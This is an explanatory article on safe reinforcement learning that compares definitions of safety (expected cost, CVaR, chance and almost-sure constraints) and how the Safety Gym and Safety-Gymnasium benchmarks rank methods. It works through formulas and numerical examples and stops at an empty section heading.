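# Comparing safe reinforcement learning methods that use different definitions of safety

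## How safe reinforcement learning methods are trained and ranked

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent takes actions in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each one. Over many attempts, it learns to prefer the actions that bring more reward. This procedure does not prevent the agent from causing damage while it learns, or from continuing to cause damage afterwards if doing so earns more reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the safety cost, and looks for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible while limiting the cost. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists robotics, autonomous driving and healthcare among its promising uses.

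Wachi and colleagues review seven common mathematical definitions of safety, and methods trained under different definitions have different targets. The tables that rank these methods mostly report a single measure of safety, the average cost, which suits only some of those targets.

### A robot among hazards

PointGoal1 is a standard test in safe reinforcement learning. A small robot on a flat floor must reach a goal, using one actuator to turn and another to drive forwards and backwards. The floor has eight hazards, which are circles the robot can drive through, though doing so counts as unsafe. It also has a vase, which the robot may hit without penalty at this level of difficulty.

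Safety-Gymnasium's documentation page *Goal* gives the reward at each step as $r_t = (D_{last} - D_{now})\beta$, where $D_{last}$ and $D_{now}$ are the distances to the goal before and after the step and $\beta$ is a scaling constant. The robot earns reward for driving towards the goal and loses reward for driving away. It gets a bonus for reaching the goal, which then moves to a new place. Entering a hazard incurs safety cost. Each attempt ends after 1,000 steps, and the next begins with a new random layout.

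Each such attempt is called an episode. The policy is the rule that turns the robot's sensor readings into actions. It is usually a neural network, and training adjusts it. The total reward in an episode is the return, and the total safety cost is the episode cost. Raising the return can also raise the episode cost, because the quickest way to the goal often runs through a hazard.

Subtracting the cost from the reward can make unsafe behaviour worthwhile for the agent. OpenAI's release note *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the trips pay well enough, reckless driving is worth the fines. The alternative is to choose an acceptable collision rate first and then adjust the fine until the car meets it. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper by Ray, Achiam and Amodei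 behind that release, adds that nobody can check before training which fine produces which level of safety. Too small a fine leads to unsafe behaviour, and too large a fine can stop the agent from learning anything.

### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard formal model for this is the constrained Markov decision process, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace to Eitan Altman's work of 1999. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, write it as

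$$\mathcal{M} = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P, r, c, \rho_0, H, d).$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states (where the robot and everything around it are) and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions. $P$ gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. The functions $r$ and $c$ assign a reward and a non-negative cost to each step. $\rho_0$ is the distribution of starting states, $H$ is the maximum number of steps, and $d$ is the budget, the episode cost that the constraint permits.

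A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Running it once produces an episode $\tau$ of some length $T \le H$. Its episode cost adds up the costs of the single steps, without discounting:

$$C(\tau) = c_0 + c_1 + \dots + c_{T-1}.$$

The return $R(\tau)$ adds up the rewards in the same way.

Averaging over all the episodes that the policy could produce gives the expected return $J_R(\pi)$ and the expected episode cost $J_C(\pi)$. The standard problem is then

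$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d.$$

This is a special case of a more general problem that Ray and colleagues state first, which is to find the policy with the highest return within some set $\Pi_C$ of admissible policies, meaning those that satisfy the constraint. A new definition of safety changes only $\Pi_C$, so two methods can share an environment, a reward and a cost function and still search different sets of policies.

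Many methods solve the standard problem with an adjustable penalty, the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$. This is the collision fine again. The agent maximises $J_R(\pi) - \lambda J_C(\pi)$, and after each round of training the algorithm updates the penalty:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\bigr),$$

with $\eta$ a small step size. Suppose the budget is 25. If the current policy averages 45, the excess of 20 pushes the penalty up, and if it averages 15, the penalty comes down. Only the average enters the update. Tetteh and Fleming point out that two policies with the same mean cost therefore get the same correction, however differently their costs fall across episodes. They also note that with neural networks the procedure does not guarantee that the final policy meets even the constraint on the mean.

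### One policy, many episode costs

The robot's policy usually produces a different cost in each episode because the layout changes, the policy may choose its actions partly at random, and the environment may respond differently to the same action. A policy therefore has a distribution of episode costs, and a single number can describe only one feature of it.

In an example from Tetteh and Fleming, a policy incurs no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, which is within a budget of 25, although one episode in ten incurs a cost of four times the budget. *SteinGate* (2026), which proposes a tail-sensitive method, describes the same flaw in limits on average cost, where many safe episodes can offset a rare catastrophe.

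The definitions of safety differ in which feature of the distribution of total episode cost they restrict. An expected-cost constraint limits the mean. A CVaR (conditional value at risk) constraint limits the mean of the worst episodes, such as the worst tenth. A chance constraint limits how often violations happen, and an almost-sure constraint requires episodes to stay within budget with probability one. A minimal-probability objective sets no limit in advance and first makes violations as rare as the environment allows. Some constraints in Wachi and colleagues' survey apply at each time step, so the distribution of episode totals is not enough to tell whether a policy complies with them.

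Constraining the mean cost became the usual choice largely because it is convenient. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so, as Wachi and colleagues explain, the expected cost has the same structure as the expected reward, and the two combine into one penalised reward that ordinary training algorithms can handle. The probability of exceeding a budget can't be split into a sum over steps in this way. This is a good reason to start with the mean, but it doesn't mean that the mean is what matters in a given application.

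### Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

Researchers mostly compare methods on a shared set of simulated tasks. Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in November 2019, combines three robots with three tasks. Point is the simple robot above, Car has two independently driven wheels, and Doggo walks on four legs. In Goal the robot moves to a series of positions, in Button it presses whichever button is lit, and in Push it moves a box to a target. Each combination has three levels: level 0 has no unsafe elements, level 1 has some, and level 2 has many. This gives 27 environments, 18 of them with constraints. Each is named for its robot, task and level, so PointGoal1 is the Point robot on the Goal task at level 1.

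Depending on the task, the robot incurs a cost when it enters a hazard, touches or moves a fragile vase, hits a fixed pillar, presses the wrong button, or runs into a moving object called a "gremlin". In Ray and colleagues' experiments, each step has a cost of 1 if anything unsafe happens and 0 otherwise, so an episode cost of 40 means that 40 of the 1,000 steps were unsafe. Those steps could be 40 separate incidents or one long stay inside a hazard.

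Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced the successor, *Safety-Gymnasium*. They rebuilt the older tasks because the software connecting them to the physics simulator had lost support after 2021. They also added new robots, new tasks and a library of 16 algorithms. In the new velocity tasks, a simulated body earns reward by running and incurs cost on every time step it exceeds a speed limit.

Safety-Gymnasium does not always count cost as its predecessor did. Ji and colleagues object that a signal of 0 or 1 loses information, because a vase that the robot nudges counts the same as one that it sends flying. Tetteh and Fleming describe the navigation cost at each step as a sum of 0-or-1 signals, one for each kind of unsafe event, so a single step can cost more than 1. The Safety-Gymnasium documentation gives a formula in which the cost of a hazard grows as the robot gets closer to its centre.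 The same budget can allow quite different amounts of unsafe driving under these rules, so anyone reproducing a result should look up which rule the installed version applies.

### The limit of 25

The environments set no budget. Ray and colleagues leave the form of the constraint and its threshold to the designers of the algorithm and the system. In their own experiments, they set the threshold to $d = 25$ and treated it as a hyperparameter, a setting the experimenter picks. With costs of 0 or 1 and 1,000 steps, this threshold allows unsafe contact on 2.5% of steps, on average.

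Ji and colleagues use the same cost limit of 25 throughout their results. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a much faster benchmark that runs on graphics processors, still classifies a policy as safe when its mean episode cost is below 25. Nothing suggests that 25 separates harmless behavior from harmful behavior, and anyone working with a real robot would have to choose a limit for that robot.

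Many formulations discount the cost, so that a cost $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ slightly below 1. Evaluations, however, usually add up the raw costs. Tomilin and colleagues, for instance, define their constraint on the discounted sum but test policies on the undiscounted one. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a common setting, a robot that incurs a cost of 1 on every fourth step of a 1,000-step episode has a discounted cost of about 25 and an undiscounted cost of 250.

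### The usual results table

A typical table has one row per task and, for each method, a mean reward and a mean cost. These are four of Ji and colleagues' results for PointGoal1, turned on their side:

| Method | Mean reward | Mean episode cost | Within 25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 26.32 | 48.20 | no |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 12.46 | 37.62 | no |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 18.99 | 22.87 | yes |
| CPO | 20.52 | 27.44 | no |

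PPO is an ordinary training algorithm that ignores cost, so it shows how much reward an agent can get when it isn't trained to avoid hazards. The two Lagrangian methods add the adjustable penalty to PPO and to a related algorithm, TRPO. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) computes a new penalty at each update.

Ray and colleagues propose reading such a table by ranking every agent that violates the constraint below every agent that satisfies it. Ji and colleagues likewise highlight the highest reward among the methods within the limit. With methods inside the limit ordered by reward, TRPO-Lagrangian comes first of these four. CPO ranks below it despite earning more reward, even though its mean cost exceeds the limit by only 2.44. A method that gives up reward to lower the cost of its worst episodes gets no credit for it in either column.

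### Two meanings of "average cost"

In safe reinforcement learning "average cost" usually means the mean of the episode cost over many episodes, and it keeps that sense below. Control theory often means something else by it. *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes the average cost criterion as a limiting average over time, and *ACPO* (2023), a paper on a constrained training algorithm, uses the formula

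$$\lim_{N \to \infty} \frac{1}{N}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} c(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right].$$

The long-run average cost is the mean cost per time step of a process that never ends. If each step has a cost of 0 or 1, the average can never exceed 1, so a limit of 25 would rule out nothing. Bad behaviour over any finite number of steps also has no effect on the average, so a machine that does damage on each of its first thousand steps and never again has a long-run average cost of zero.

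Ray and colleagues also report another average, the cost rate, which is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps. It measures how much harm the agent did while learning, but gives little information about how the finished policy behaves.

### Two policies that both pass

Suppose the budget is 25 and two methods have each produced a policy. Policy A has a cost of 20 in every episode. Policy B has a cost of 0 in 80% of episodes and 120 in the remaining 20%, which gives a mean of 24.

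| Feature of the episode cost | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 20 | 24 |
| Mean of the worst 10% of episodes | 20 | 120 |
| Episodes above the budget of 25 | 0% | 20% |
| Highest episode cost | 20 | 120 |
| Episodes with no cost at all | 0% | 80% |

A and B both stay within budget on average, and the usual table would list their means as 20 and 24. B would rank first if it earned slightly more reward. But the method behind A may have been designed to keep every episode within budget, and this may have reduced its reward.

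Which policy is safer depends on what a unit of cost represents. If it is a scuff that routine maintenance can fix, A is the better choice because it never exceeds the budget. If any contact could injure someone, B is better because it avoids contact in four out of five episodes, while A makes contact in every episode.

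## Identifying a method's definition: limits on average cost, worst cases and the chance of a violation

Papers on safe reinforcement learning usually state their definition of safety early on, in the formula after the words "subject to". The algorithm may enforce something different, so it helps to check the safety critic and the update of the penalty weight $\lambda$ as well. The safety critic is a neural network that takes the current state and action and predicts the mean of the future cost, its whole distribution, or the probability of staying safe, depending on the method. The update of $\lambda$ compares some statistic of the costs with the budget. The weight settles only when that statistic equals the budget, or when the weight has fallen to zero because the statistic is below the budget. For a Lagrangian method, this statistic is therefore the best single guide to what training constrains.

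These three places can give different definitions of safety within one paper. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) first states a limit on the expected discounted cost and notes that a risk measure may replace the expectation. Its safety critic learns the distribution of discounted costs, and training penalizes the policy for the upper tail of that distribution. The penalty weight depends on the mean undiscounted cost of the worst episodes in a window of recent ones. A reader who checked only the stated constraint would classify the method as limiting expected cost, although training limits the tail.

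Ten episode costs will serve as an example for each definition. Suppose the budget is 25 and a policy has produced

$$0,\ 0,\ 5,\ 10,\ 10,\ 15,\ 20,\ 30,\ 50,\ 90.$$

### Expected cost

The standard expected-cost constraint is $J_C(\pi) \le d$ or, in papers that discount costs, $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right] \le d$. The ten costs have a mean of 23, so the policy satisfies the constraint even though one episode cost 90. *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) gives a smaller example in which most episodes exceed the limit. An agent makes two decisions, each time either staying put or moving. Each move earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1. The limit is 1.95, and the policy moves with probability 0.9 at each decision. Its expected cost is 1.8, which is within the limit, but it moves twice, at a cost of 2, in 81% of episodes.

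Lagrangian methods enforce this constraint with the adjustable penalty $\lambda$. In each round, the algorithm runs the current policy for a batch of episodes and trains one critic to predict future reward and another to predict future cost. It then changes the policy to prefer actions with a high predicted reward minus $\lambda$ times the predicted cost, and updates $\lambda$. The penalty grows as long as the mean cost exceeds the budget, even while the mean is falling, so it peaks just as the policy reaches the budget and tends to push the cost well below it. The penalty then shrinks and the cost may climb again. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the policy may violate its constraint while $\lambda$ is still adapting, and that physical systems often need separate safeguards during both training and deployment.

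Implementations differ in how they estimate the average cost used to update the penalty. Some average the costs of recent episodes. SAC-Lagrangian adds the penalty to soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses stored experience. As Yang and colleagues describe it, SAC-Lagrangian uses the critic's predicted cost instead of averaging recent episodes. If the critic underestimates the cost, the penalty can fall while real episodes still exceed the cost limit. For this reason, Keswani and colleagues use observed costs in their penalty update.

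Constrained policy optimization (CPO) has the same target and a different procedure. At each update it looks for a small change $\Delta\theta$ in the policy's parameters that solves

$$\max_{\Delta\theta}\ g^\top \Delta\theta \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi_k) + b^\top \Delta\theta \le d, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta\theta^\top F \Delta\theta \le \varepsilon.$$

Here $g$ and $b$ are the estimated gradients of reward and cost, and $\pi_k$ is the current policy. The matrix $F$ measures how much a change in parameters alters the policy's choice of actions, so the last condition keeps the new policy close to the current one, within a region called the trust region. If the mean cost is 28 and the budget is 25, the update must lower the predicted cost by at least 3. Among the updates that do, CPO picks the one with the highest predicted reward. Since these predictions are linear approximations,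 CPO then runs a line search. It checks the full step against the estimated reward and cost, and shortens the step until both checks pass.

Sometimes no step in the trust region is predicted to meet the cost limit. If the mean cost is 45 and the largest predicted reduction is 8, CPO can't reach the limit of 25 in one update. It then takes a recovery step, which ignores reward and reduces the predicted cost as much as the trust region allows. CPO may take several such steps before it optimizes reward again.

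The phrase "worst-case" can mislead. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), which introduced CPO, proves a bound on "worst-case constraint violation", and *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes CPO in similar terms. This bound limits how far the *expected* cost can exceed its limit after an update, but doesn't separately limit the cost of the worst episodes. The practical algorithm also only approximates the update in the theory, which would take steps too small to be useful. A CPO policy can therefore finish above its limit even on average, as it did on PointGoal1, where the mean cost was 27.44.

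### The average of the worst episodes

A CVaR constraint requires the mean cost of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes to stay within the budget. In the example, the worst 20% are the episodes that cost 50 and 90. Their mean is 70, so the policy that met the expected-cost constraint fails this one by a wide margin.

Most papers write CVaR in a form due to Rockafellar and Uryasev. With $\alpha$ as the size of the tail, it is

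$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_{\nu}\left\{\nu + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(C-\nu)^+\bigr]\right\},$$

where $(C-\nu)^+$ is the amount by which the episode cost exceeds a threshold $\nu$, or zero if it doesn't. For the ten costs and $\alpha = 0.2$:

| Threshold $\nu$ | Mean excess over $\nu$ | $\nu$ + mean excess / 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 | 115 |
| 20 | 11 | 75 |
| 30 | 8 | 70 |
| 50 | 4 | 70 |
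| 60 | 3 | 75 |
| 90 | 0 | 90 |

The minimum is 70, and every threshold from 30 to 50 attains it. Averaging the two numbers directly would be simpler here, but the minimization helps during training because it turns the tail average into an ordinary expectation plus one extra number, $\nu$, which the algorithm can learn along with the policy.

Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, build their method on this. They minimise one expected cost while constraining the CVaR of another. With reward in place of the first cost, their penalised objective is

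$$\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \min_{\pi,\,\nu}\ \left\{-J_R(\pi) + \lambda\left(\nu + \frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}\bigl[(C-\nu)^+\bigr] - d\right)\right\}.$$

Training adjusts the threshold $\nu$, the policy and the weight $\lambda$. The threshold rises if more than a fraction $\alpha$ of episodes have costs above it and falls if fewer do, so it settles at the cost that separates the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes from the rest. Policy updates then aim to increase reward while reducing the amount by which the costs of those worst episodes exceed $\nu$. The weight $\lambda$ rises while the estimated CVaR exceeds the budget.

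In some of their algorithms, the policy also receives an input that tracks the cost so far against $\nu$. The policy needs this input because one more unit of cost adds its full amount to the penalty if the episode is already past the threshold, but adds nothing if the episode ends below it. Chow and colleagues prove that their algorithms converge to locally optimal policies, and test them on an optimal stopping problem and on choosing advertisements.

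Learning from the tail alone uses data poorly. At $\alpha = 0.1$, only about ten episodes in a hundred exceed the threshold and tell the algorithm anything about how to shorten the tail. Yang and colleagues consider direct sampling too expensive for long episodes. Their method, Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic (WCSAC), replaces the critic of SAC-Lagrangian with a distributional one, which predicts both the mean $Q^c$ and the variance $V^c$ of the cost still to come. If that cost follows a normal distribution, its CVaR has a closed form:

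$$\Gamma(s,a,\alpha) = Q^c(s,a) + \frac{\phi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\sqrt{V^c(s,a)},$$

where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The multiplier on the standard deviation is about 1.40 at $\alpha = 0.2$, about 1.75 at $\alpha = 0.1$, and zero at $\alpha = 1$, where only the mean is left. WCSAC then uses $\Gamma$ wherever SAC-Lagrangian uses the expected cost.

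Assuming a normal distribution is convenient but often inaccurate, because costs can't be negative and a few bad episodes can stretch the upper tail. The ten example costs have a mean of 23 and a standard deviation of about 26.6, so the formula puts the mean of the worst 20% at about 60, but it is actually 70. An algorithm that relied on the formula would stop correcting too early.

Keswani and colleagues avoid assuming a shape for the cost distribution by training their critic to predict quantiles of the cost. A quantile is the level that a given share of outcomes stays below, and the critic can predict one for any share. They estimate the CVaR by averaging quantiles drawn from the top fraction $\alpha$, and prove that the error of this estimate is at most the root-mean-square error of the quantiles divided by $\sqrt{\alpha}$. This bound is about 3 times the quantile error for the worst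 tenth of outcomes and 10 times for the worst hundredth, so the guarantee weakens as the tail gets smaller.

Both kinds of critic predict the tail of the cost *from a given state and action*, which can differ from the tail across episodes. Suppose half of all layouts lead to a cost of exactly 0 and the other half to exactly 40, and the robot can see which layout it has. The cost is then certain from each starting state, so a perfect critic predicts no spread. Its CVaR estimates average 20 over starting states, which is within a budget of 25, but the worst tenth of episodes cost 40. An algorithm that averages the critic's output in its penalty update, as SAC-Lagrangian does, can miss this variation. Computing the CVaR of finished episodes, as Keswani and colleagues do for their penalty, will detect it.

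CVaR constraints also work with trust regions. *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (Kim and Oh, 2022) uses the normal approximation in a CPO-style update that can learn from stored experience. When no update in the trust region satisfies the constraint, the method only reduces the CVaR, as its counterpart to CPO's recovery step. Kim and Oh criticize WCSAC partly because heavy violations early in training can raise its penalty so much that the policy becomes overly conservative. A low cost in a results table may then result from the penalty rather than the stricter definition.

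### Two opposite meanings of α

In some papers $\alpha$ is the fraction of episodes in the tail, and in others it is the fraction outside the tail. Under the second convention, the formula above has $1/(1-\alpha)$ in place of $1/\alpha$, and $\alpha = 0.9$ refers to the worst 10% of episodes. For the ten example costs, "CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$" is 70 under the first convention and 28.75, the mean of the worst 80%, under the second.

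| Source | How it uses the symbol |
|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | $\alpha$ is the tail, and $\alpha = 1$ gives the mean |
| Keswani and colleagues | $\epsilon$ is the tail, and $\alpha$ is an unrelated exploration weight |
| Chow and colleagues | $\alpha$ is the complement in the formula, but the text describes the worst $\alpha$-fraction of losses |
| Kim and Oh | $\alpha$ is the complement in the general formula and the tail in the normal approximation |

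Chow and colleagues also use $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differently in their two constraints. In the CVaR constraint, $\alpha$ is the confidence level and $\beta$ is the cost limit, while in the chance constraint, $\alpha$ is the cost limit and $\beta$ is the permitted probability.

The definition of $\alpha$ can matter a great deal. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that aims to keep every episode within budget, and compares it with a CVaR baseline at $\alpha = 0.01$, described as an approximation of that stricter requirement. The formula in the main text has $1/(1-\alpha)$. Read literally, the baseline would constrain the mean cost of the worst 99% of episodes, which is almost the ordinary mean and would be an odd way to approximate near-certain safety.

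The implementation appendix implies the opposite reading. Its procedure sorts $n$ sampled costs and averages those from position $\lceil n(1-\alpha)\rceil$ upwards. With 1,000 samples and $\alpha = 0.01$, the position is 990, so the estimate covers roughly the ten worst costs. Just before the procedure, the appendix also restates the definition with the complement convention. The experiment makes sense only if 0.01 is the size of the tail, which is how the procedure uses it, so the experiment very likely used that convention. Someone who rebuilt the baseline from the main-text formula would get something close to an expected-cost method, and might conclude that CVaR constraints do little to limit tail costs.

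The quickest way to tell what $\alpha$ means is to find the value at which the formula reduces to the mean. If that value is 1, $\alpha$ is the fraction of outcomes in the tail, and if it is 0, $\alpha$ is the fraction outside the tail. If the code is available, running it on ten known numbers is more reliable.

### The chance of a violation

A chance constraint sets a limit $\delta$ on the probability of a violation:

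$$\Pr(\text{violation}) \le \delta.$$

Papers that limit the chance of a violation define a violation in two ways. Chow and colleagues count an episode as a violation when its total cost reaches a limit. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, require the system to remain in a set of safe states for the whole episode with probability at least $1-\delta$, so a single unsafe step is a violation. Of the ten example episodes, three cost more than the budget of 25 and eight have some cost, so the same policy has a violation rate of 30% under the first definition and 80% under the second.

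A chance constraint does not account for the size of a violation. If the episode that cost 90 had cost 900, both rates would be unchanged. Chow and colleagues describe a chance constraint as a limit on the value-at-risk, the cost level where the tail of the distribution begins, and criticise this measure for ignoring the size of the losses beyond that level.

The whole-episode constraint of Chen and colleagues is also hard to train on because it doesn't distinguish between more and less severe violations. With an expected-cost constraint, going from 40 unsafe steps to 30 lowers the cost by 10, and the algorithm can trace the change to the actions that came before each unsafe step. Under the whole-episode constraint, an episode with 40 unsafe steps and one with 30 both count as unsafe. Let $G$ be 1 if every step is safe and 0 otherwise. $G$ is a product over steps, so it can't be split into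 a separate contribution from each step, as a sum can.

Chen and colleagues nonetheless derive the gradient directly. Writing $\theta$ for the policy's parameters, it is

$$\nabla_\theta \Pr(\text{safe episode}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,G \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

The algorithm runs an episode and, if every step was safe, makes all the actions in it more likely. If any step was unsafe, $G$ is zero, so the episode contributes nothing to the estimate. A policy that is safe in 2% of episodes therefore gets a safety signal from only those episodes, when it most needs correcting.

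Chen and colleagues' improved version adds a critic that predicts the probability of remaining safe until the end. It weights each action by this probability if the episode has been safe up to that point. If the robot makes its first mistake at step 600, the earlier actions still contribute to the update. They prove that this reduces the variance of the weights. They also suggest that the full gradient estimate becomes less noisy, but call this an intuition because the proof leaves out the $\log \pi$ term.

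The penalty update shows that this method constrains how often episodes are unsafe. After each episode, $\lambda$ changes by $\eta\,(1 - \delta - G)$. With $\delta = 0.05$, a safe episode lowers the penalty by $0.05\eta$ and an unsafe one raises it by $0.95\eta$, so the two balance when one episode in twenty is unsafe. The update does not use the size of the cost. Chen and colleagues prove that the constraint holds on average over the policies produced in training, but their proof covers a version that re-optimises the policy almost fully after every change in the penalty, while their experiments make one policy update each time.

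### A chance constraint on a humanoid and a drone

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply a method called RSGF-RL to real robots. It does without a penalty weight. At each update it first computes the step $p$ that the ordinary algorithm PPO would take, and then looks for the closest step $\xi$ that satisfies

$$a\,V(\theta) + \nabla V(\theta)^\top \xi + \frac{b}{2}\lVert \xi \rVert^2 \le 0.$$

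$V$ is the amount by which the policy violates the constraint, and is negative when the policy is within the limit; $a$ and $b$ are positive constants. If $V$ is well below zero, the PPO step usually passes unchanged. If $V$ is positive, the step has to reduce it. When no step meets the condition, the method follows the negative gradient of $V$, much as CPO does in recovery. Mestres and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a policy that starts out safe stays close to safe during training. How close depends on the bias of the estimates and the number of episodes per update.

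Their theory allows the formula after "subject to" to be a chance constraint. For the robots, though, they report that the yes-or-no signal tended to stall learning, so they trained on a substitute. In its simplest form, an unsafe step costs $1 - \delta/H$ and a safe step costs $-\delta/H$, where $H$ is the number of steps, and the expected sum must not exceed zero. Without discounting, the policy may therefore average at most $\delta$ unsafe steps per episode. The probability of at least one unsafe step can't exceed that average, so it is also at most $\delta$, which satisfies the chance constraint. The version they used also raises the cost near the edge of the safe set, to keep the robot away from it.

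All three signs indicate that the robots were trained under a very tight constraint on expected cost. The critic predicts a discounted sum of costs, and the update depends on the mean of these sums. The experiments support the optimiser and the substitute cost, but they provide little evidence about training directly on the probability of a violation.

The humanoid, a Unitree G1, had $\delta = 0.1$. While walking, it had to keep its base at least 0.67 metres high and its tilt within set limits. Squatting and crawling had separate height limits. The drone, a small Crazyflie, had $\delta = 0.05$ and had to stay 0.1 metres away from obstacles and the edge of its arena. Mestres and colleagues trained all the policies in simulation and ran them on the hardware without further training. In the simulated squatting task, RSGF-RL violated its limit in fewer episodes than CPO and PPO-Lagrangian. It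 also earned more reward than CPO and about as much as PPO-Lagrangian. PPO with a fixed penalty did about as well as RSGF-RL when the penalty was well chosen, but the right value depended heavily on the task.

Discounting weakens the link between the substitute and the chance constraint. The Mestres and colleagues appendix gives the corrected bound on the probability of a violation as

$$\delta \cdot \frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{-k}.$$

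Mestres and colleagues trained with $\gamma = 0.99$. A humanoid episode lasts ten seconds at 50 decisions per second, or 500 steps, and the bound on the probability of a violation comes to about 3. For the drone, with 1,000 steps, it is about 115. A probability can't exceed 1, so neither bound guarantees anything, and the evidence that these robots are safe is their measured violation rates. They acknowledge that their bounds are loose compared with the safety they measured, and they give a tighter limit that would restore the guarantee but make the policy more conservative.

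### What a discounted budget permits

The same problem affects every definition that adds up costs over time, as with the robot whose discounted cost of 25 hid a raw cost of 250. In general, if a policy incurs an average cost $\bar c$ on each of $H$ steps, its discounted total is

$$\bar c\,\frac{1-\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $H = 1{,}000$, the fraction is almost exactly 100, a tenth of the number of steps. If cost accumulates at a constant rate, the discounted limit must therefore be 2.5 to hold the raw cost to 25.

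The gap depends strongly on the discount factor:

| Discount factor $\gamma$ | Raw cost over 1,000 steps when the discounted total is 25 |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 250 |
| 0.995 | about 126 |
| 0.999 | about 40 |
| 1 | 25 |

These conversions hold only for a constant rate. A robot that spends the first 100 steps in a hazard, at a cost of 1 per step, has a discounted cost of about 63 at $\gamma = 0.99$. If it spends the last 100 steps there instead, the undiscounted cost is still 100, but the discounted cost is less than 0.01. A discounted limit can therefore leave late accidents almost unconstrained. A CVaR constraint has the same weakness if it ranks episodes by discounted cost, because an episode that goes wrong only near the end won't appear among the worst.

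Some papers state the limit per step, which requires another conversion. *TRC* (2023), which presents the trust-region CVaR method that Kim and Oh extended, writes CPO's constraint as a discounted cost of at most $d/(1-\gamma)$, and Kim and Oh write their CVaR limit the same way. At $\gamma = 0.99$, $d = 0.025$ means a discounted total of 2.5, or a raw cost of 25 over 1,000 steps if the cost per step is constant. Using the usual limit of 25 as $d$ would allow a discounted total of 2,500, which a robot with a maximum cost of 1 per step could never reach. Mestres and colleagues also apply the limit of their PPO-Lagrangian baseline to the mean cost per step.

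Papers often list the discount factor for costs separately from the one for rewards, and it can vary between methods in the same comparison. Sootla and colleagues set it to 1 for their own method and let it vary for the others. Chow and colleagues leave costs undiscounted in their chance-constrained problem, on the grounds that in engineering a future threat often matters as much as a present one, but they discount costs in their CVaR problem. A method trained to a discounted limit of 25 may have satisfied its constraint even if a results table shows an undiscounted cost of 100.

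## Identifying a method's definition: certainty and the lowest achievable risk

Limits on the mean cost, the tail of the cost or the chance of a violation all allow some bad episodes. Almost-sure constraints allow none, and minimal-probability objectives allow only as many as the environment makes unavoidable. Papers on the last two tend to share the terms "hard constraints" and "persistent safety", so it is safer to classify a method by its formulas.

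### A limit that every episode must meet

An almost-sure constraint can apply to the whole episode or to each step. For a whole-episode budget $d$ the formula is

$$\Pr\bigl(C(\tau) \le d\bigr) = 1,$$

and for a limit $b$ at every step it is

$$\Pr(c_t \le b) = 1 \quad \text{for every step } t.$$

Three of the ten example episodes cost more than the budget of 25, and one would have been enough for the policy to fail.

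Neither formula implies the other. With a per-step limit of 0.1 and an episode budget of 25, a robot that incurs a cost of 0.1 on each of 1,000 steps meets the limit but exceeds the budget, because its episode cost is 100. A robot whose only cost is 20 on a single step stays within the budget but far exceeds the per-step limit. If each step costs either 0 or 1, any per-step limit below 1 forbids all unsafe contact, which is the same as a budget of zero.

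*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) shows how to turn a budget into a per-step limit that changes over time. The cost of the next step must not exceed the remaining budget, so a robot that has used 22 of a budget of 25 may incur a cost of at most 3. The paper also describes a third formulation, the state constraint, which limits the *expected* discounted number of visits to unsafe states. As written, this is an expected-cost constraint, although the paper lists it among problems whose constraints must hold almost surely. The two kinds of constraint are equivalent only when the limit is zero. Costs can't be negative, so an expected cost of zero means the cost is zero with probability 1.

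The phrase "at every step" can also mislead. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes "anytime" constraints, which must hold at every step almost surely, and mentions algorithms that handle them by tracking the cumulative cost. An inequality that limits the running total is equivalent to a whole-episode budget, because the total never falls, whereas one that limits $c_t$ alone is a per-step limit.

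### The Sauté construction

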